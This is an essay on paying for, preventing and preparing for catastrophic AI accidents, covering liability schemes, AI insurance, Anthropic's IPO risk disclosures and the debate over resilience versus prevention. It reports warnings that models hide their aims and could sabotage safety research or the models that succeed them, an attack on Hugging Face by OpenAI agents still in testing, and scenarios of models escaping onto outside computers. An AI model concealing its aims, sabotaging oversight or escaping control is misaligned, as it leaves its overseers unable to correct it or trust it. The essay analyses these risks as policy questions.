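After a serious accident, nuclear operators give up several legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. On its own, the limit on operators' liability would be bad for the public, because it gives them less reason to be careful. But a reactor operator also needs a licence and has government inspectors on site. Operators also share part of the cost of an accident at any plant, which gives each of them a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants.

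Insurers paid roughly $70 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, well within the limit. The system has never had to cover a much larger accident. Fukushima suggests that $16 billion would be far too little, since compensation alone is expected to exceed 9 trillion yen, roughly $60 billion. Japanese law set no limit on TEPCO's liability, but the company could not pay, and the government had to take it over and lend the money. Unlimited liability gave TEPCO's managers a strong financial reason to build a higher sea wall, but they put it off.

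Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI companies a similar limit on damages in return for certified safety practices. They think this voluntary scheme would encourage companies to document their risks by rewarding those that did. It could work for companies that fear lawsuits but could survive losing them. A company that would go bankrupt anyway gains little from a limit on damages, so certification would have to be a condition of operating rather than optional.

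A shared fund is also harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear power. The United States has more than 90 large reactors, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If six of them had to split $1 trillion equally, each would owe about $167 billion. They might all be short of money at once, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably lower the other companies' value too.

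### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on October 26, 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with little supervision. The prospectus has 335 pages, 93 of which list risks. SpaceX's prospectus had 38 such pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

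*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a more specific warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Anthropic also told investors that its ability to measure whether its models are safe "may decline" because they have become better at concealing their aims. Because Claude now does much of the company's safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors. The company may also develop models faster than it can evaluate and safeguard them.

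Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company may be unable to buy cover for some AI risks at a reasonable price, or at all. Its insurance has already fallen short once, when it did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

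These warnings are weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, because investors can sue over one that was left out. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In the published accounts, Anthropic gives no probability for any of these disasters. Mowshowitz thinks the company played the danger down to sound like a normal business. The warning about insurance is better evidence, because the company has tried to buy such cover and knows what insurers offer.

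Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any AI developer could damage its business. So it already has a reason to care about its competitors' safety, as a nuclear operator does, but it has no power to inspect them.

### What insurers cover

Most business insurance predates AI agents and neither mentions AI nor excludes it, but insurers have begun to add exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in 49 states by the middle of 2026. The exclusions are for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. Few insurers have put them into their policies so far. Some of the wording is very broad. For example, an exclusion for any loss "arising out of" AI-generated output might apply to a factory accident because an engineer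 had used a chatbot to draft the safety manual.

Cyber insurance does not fill this gap. Cyber policies usually exclude injuries and physical damage because insurers designed them for stolen data and lost income, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, such a policy might pay to restore them but not compensate for patients' deaths.

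Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, but these can be narrow too. According to the Bloomberg Law article, some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. Every frontier model is a black box to some degree, so this exclusion could remove most of the cover.

The sums insured are also small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. At $13 million per death, $300 million would cover compensation for 23 deaths, fewer than half the number that counts as a catastrophe under the state laws.

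Insurers disagree about whether AI needs separate policies. Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh regards AI as a new way of causing familiar kinds of harm, and thinks separate policies would complicate claims. Vikram Desai of Accenture expects insurers to treat AI as they treated cyber risk, which they gradually excluded from general policies and then covered separately. Either approach could work for ordinary accidents, but insurers would still lack the money for a disaster that hit thousands of their customers at once, which a fault in a widely used model might cause.

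Several specialists told CNBC that insurers may impose their own AI safety standards before governments do. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurers had done little to improve their customers' security, partly because they lacked good data on which precautions work. AI insurers have even less data of this kind.

### Should the government pay for the rest?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and the US government agreed to share the largest losses. It now pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, until the total for the year reaches $100 billion. The law covers violence by people who want to intimidate the public or influence the government, so an attack by terrorists using AI could qualify, but a disaster caused by an escaped AI agent probably would not.

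Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, has proposed a broader scheme in which the government would be the insurer of last resort for AI catastrophes. Each developer would pay the government a yearly fee based on experts' estimates of the catastrophic risk it creates. The developer would owe the fee whether or not a disaster happened, and could lower it by becoming safer.

The main objection to any government guarantee is that it can encourage the risks it covers. If taxpayers rather than companies must pay for the damage, the companies have even less reason to be careful. Trout's fee is meant to prevent this, but it would depend on very uncertain estimates, and companies would lobby for low ones. Yet even without such a scheme, a government would face enormous pressure to help the victims of a catastrophe, and if it did, it would in effect have insured the companies for free.

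Carpenter and colleagues argue that governments need estimates of possible losses from AI because the public may have to pay for some of them. American officials already ask insurers to assess hypothetical terrorist attacks, and could add the failure of a widely used AI model to those scenarios. They would then at least learn how much of the loss private insurers had excluded.

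## Is it better to prevent disasters or to prepare for them?

Most of the controls that critics want at AI companies are meant to prevent disasters. A society can also prepare to survive one, for example by stocking masks, installing backup power and using software that staff can repair quickly. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known case for preparation long before modern AI.

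### Trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasted anticipation (predicting dangers and preventing them) with resilience (recovering from the dangers that appear and learning from them). He thought resilience usually works better, and he called the demand for proof of safety before use "trial without error".

He started by observing that the same thing often causes both safety and harm. A drug cures some patients and injures others, so banning it prevents the cures as well as the injuries. He added that taking risks made some countries rich, and that people in rich countries live longer and have fewer accidents at work. Money spent on preventing one imagined danger also can't be spent on general defences, such as good hospitals, that help against many dangers. He therefore wanted to judge a technology by its net benefit, even if it could do harm.

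Four days after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island began, Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that the accident did not refute his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

But Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. As Short explained in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), he preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If either condition fails, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation. That rule supports some prevention for AI. A company can easily predict that someone will ask a model for help with a known pathogen, and it can filter such requests. The rule gives much less support to controls against dangers that nobody can yet describe.

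Wildavsky's argument also depends on failures staying separate, and Short pointed out that in large, closely connected systems they often don't. Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms for society as a whole, which does little to reassure people harmed by others' errors.

Drug regulation shows how hard it is to use history to settle the argument. Wildavsky complained that exhaustive testing delays useful medicines. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, noted that Wildavsky also credited nutrition and sanitation more than medicine for longer lives, which makes the delays look less harmful. In 1960 an American drug reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. The drug caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children, very few of them in the United States. Wildavsky's defenders can answer that patients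 who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to count.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, with people still in control. They think AI mostly amplifies existing dangers. Terrorists will probably use AI, but they can also find information about weapons elsewhere online, and restrictions on dangerous materials hinder them either way.

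They oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If only a few models were legal, many products would have the same weaknesses. If a thief copied one of those models, a society that had relied on restricting access would have few other defences.

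Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), recommends using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening prevents attacks, so their disagreement with the critics is often about where to prevent a disaster, at the AI company or at a later point, such as the companies that sell DNA.

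In autumn 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that governments drastically underinvest in protection against catastrophes. They cited a 2019 report, published before COVID-19, which warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, or roughly $8 billion to $16 billion worldwide. If such a pandemic had a 1% chance of happening each year (an invented figure), the expected economic loss alone would be about $50 billion a year. Preparation would then pay for itself by preventing a third of that loss, even if it saved no lives.

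Most governments did not prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor think voters reward spending on relief more than on preparation. This is awkward for their proposal that governments rely on resilience, because governments neglected it even when it was cheap and the warnings were clear. They reply that restricting AI only looks easier because a president can do it alone, whereas resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies.

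Others doubt that AI will stay a normal technology. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify extraordinary restrictions. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and soon exceed the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor assume.

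In their 2025 essay, they expected risks to arise mainly from AI in use rather than in development. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke in. But the attack also shows resilience working as it should, since Hugging Face's ordinary security team stopped it and the damage was small.

### Models that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model after its release. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in May 2026 that the best AI available to the public was at most a few months behind the frontier. Restricting closed models therefore delays attackers by only months, and hospitals have to be able to withstand attacks by people who already have such models.

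However, Wildavsky's trial and error also works poorly when nobody can undo a release. Resilience is the main defence against models already released, but there is still one chance for prevention with the next model, just before its release.

Supporters of open models think wide access makes people safer. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that wide access lets defenders secure their own systems, and that concentrated power is the greater danger. He says he would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself posed a material risk of extinction.

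His argument is fairly persuasive for cyberattacks. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post, argues that AI will probably favour defenders in the long run, by making faults cheap to fix and giving small organisations round-the-clock security. Kapoor and Narayanan point to earlier tools that could find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence.

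The transition could still be dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. A hospital may need weeks to test and install a repair, and cannot always switch off the equipment in the meantime.

### When a disease outruns the response

Suppose that an attack infects 100 people before anyone notices, and that the number of people infected doubles every $T$ days. After $t$ days the number is

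$$N(t) = 100 \times 2^{t/T}.$$

| Doubling time | Infected after 30 days | After 60 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | About 100,000 | About 100 million | Limited only by the world's population |
| 6 days | 3,200 | About 100,000 | About 10 million |
| 10 days | 800 | 6,400 | About 100,000 |

Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, so the highest figures are too high. But the figures still show why a vaccine alone would come too late. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months, and governments have since adopted a goal of 100 days.

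Preparation can greatly reduce deaths from a contagious pathogen, but only prevention can keep them near zero. In the last row, masks, tests and clean air slow the spread from the first day, which few governments managed in 2020. The outbreak would then still be fairly small when a vaccine arrived. Even then, if the disease killed 1% of those infected, about 1,000 people would die, 20 times the number in the state AI laws.

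### What delay costs

Holding back a useful model can also cost lives. If it would save $B$ lives a year and a company delays it by $t$ years, the delay costs $B \times t$ lives. If the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe with $H$ deaths by $d$, it saves lives on balance when

$$d \times H > B \times t.$$

Suppose that a model would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine. Delaying it by three months would mean 2,500 more deaths. To make up for that, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by at least 0.25 percentage points. If the model would save a million lives a year, the delay would have to reduce that chance by at least 25 percentage points. People who expect very large benefits from AI should therefore require a larger reduction in risk to justify a delay, unless they expect the dangers to be equally large.

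If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, a short delay probably does less harm than this, because hospitals would need years to adopt the new medicine anyway. They acknowledge that attackers, unlike hospitals, do not have to wait for organisations to adapt. Their account of how technology spreads therefore makes a brief delay easier to justify, though it does not justify a long ban.

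A delay by one company may achieve little if its competitors carry on, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to hold back. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the leading company is three months ahead and pauses for a year, it delays a new danger by three months at most.

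The objection does not apply to safeguards that barely slow a company down, such as isolating its test computers properly. The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma may also be wrong. Axios quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. A company that believed this would not want to race if everyone else had stopped, because its own staff could die too. To stop, it would need reliable evidence that the others had stopped, rather than the threat of punishment.

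OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a call in July for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky advances. A month earlier, OpenAI had proposed an international body that could slow AI development so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Slowing development in this way would be a preventive measure that gives society more time to prepare.

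### Can safeguards make a disaster worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safeguards could make an AI disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. Similarly, if an AI failure is certain and more powerful AI fails more disastrously, a safeguard that postpones the first failure makes it deadlier, because AI will have become more powerful by then. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.

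The argument survives some doubt about whether the failure is certain. Suppose that a safeguard has a chance $q$ of preventing the failure altogether, but otherwise multiplies the deaths by $g$ because the failure comes later. The safeguard lowers the expected toll of that failure only if

$$(1-q) \times g < 1, \quad\text{or}\quad q > 1 - \frac{1}{g}.$$

The safeguard needs a more than 50% chance of complete success if waiting doubles the deaths, and a chance of about 89% if waiting multiplies them by nine.

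Some optimists hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which destruction does not. Others want to limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, but they doubt that these could keep up with ever more powerful AI, and they point out that nothing can revive the dead. If they are right, preparing for disasters does not answer their argument either.

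The third reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Suppose that a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, another in two years would kill 90,000, and a safeguard could prevent only the first. With the safeguard, the first disaster to occur would be nine times as deadly, but 10,000 fewer people would die overall. Cappelen and colleagues accept this reasoning if the later disaster is bound to happen, but they argue that the smaller disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent the larger one.

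Their argument therefore depends heavily on people learning from the smaller disaster. AI development would not automatically stop after an accident, as a climb does after a fall. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would probably change policy far more than the breaches of 2026 did, but allowing it to happen in the hope of a better response would be an appalling gamble.

The argument is more useful as a warning about safeguards that mainly help companies build and sell stronger models. It applies much less to limits on what a model can do, or to DNA screening, which doesn't make AI more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of the argument, and these would amount to stopping AI from becoming more powerful.

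### Who is planning for the day after?

AI companies' policies cover preparation much less thoroughly than prevention. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the policies concentrate on tests, release decisions and limits on use, and don't adequately cover how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if those measures failed. For example, they include no clear plan for a model that escapes onto outside computers but fails to improve itself.

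According to Mengesha, companies would rather leave the work of preparing to someone else, because each pays for its own preparations while most of the benefit goes to others. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans that state what they would do in set scenarios and what would trigger action. Officials would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. One plan might require developers to search their logs whenever AI agents attack another company, which might have helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the attackers sooner in July 2026.

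The registry is still a proposal, but other fields have similar arrangements. International health rules, for example, require governments to report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing them. Mengesha still considers prevention the better investment against existential risk and does not want preparation to replace it.

China has begun to include AI in its general emergency planning. Its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

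American companies are planning too, though partly for the political consequences. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies privately thinking through the public revolt that might follow a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders, whom Axios does not name, expect a major event within six to 12 months. The companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress and shaping the laws that would follow.

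OpenAI told Axios that its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. In Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, security executive Greg Notch calls Dario Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over the internet "far-fetched". Narayanan and Kapoor, who usually reject such warnings, think this one at least deserves study.

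Drafting laws in advance is sensible, even if companies do it partly out of self-interest. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that governments in a crisis use existing mechanisms more often than they invent new ones. But a draft law will not restore a city's water supply, and the companies could help more directly by agreeing with utilities and hospitals on whom to call, which systems to shut down first and how to share evidence.

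### Where the two approaches compete

Prevention and preparation usually draw on different budgets. Money an AI company spends on testing a model would not otherwise pay for a government's vaccine factories. But the two compete for legislators' attention and for the few specialists who understand both AI and security.

The sharpest conflict is over access to AI, and more money would not resolve it. Narayanan and Kapoor want several competing developers, open models, and AI tools for many defenders. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while staying ready to change course. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would instead want a few closely guarded developers.

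But many measures serve both approaches. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems however AI develops, and people who fear superintelligence want most of the same measures.

Even restricting access to a model can help defenders prepare, if they use the delay. When a company gives security teams a new hacking model three months before everyone else, those teams can find and fix many software flaws before attackers get the model. But if hospitals do not install the fixes, attackers will be able to exploit the same flaws three months later.
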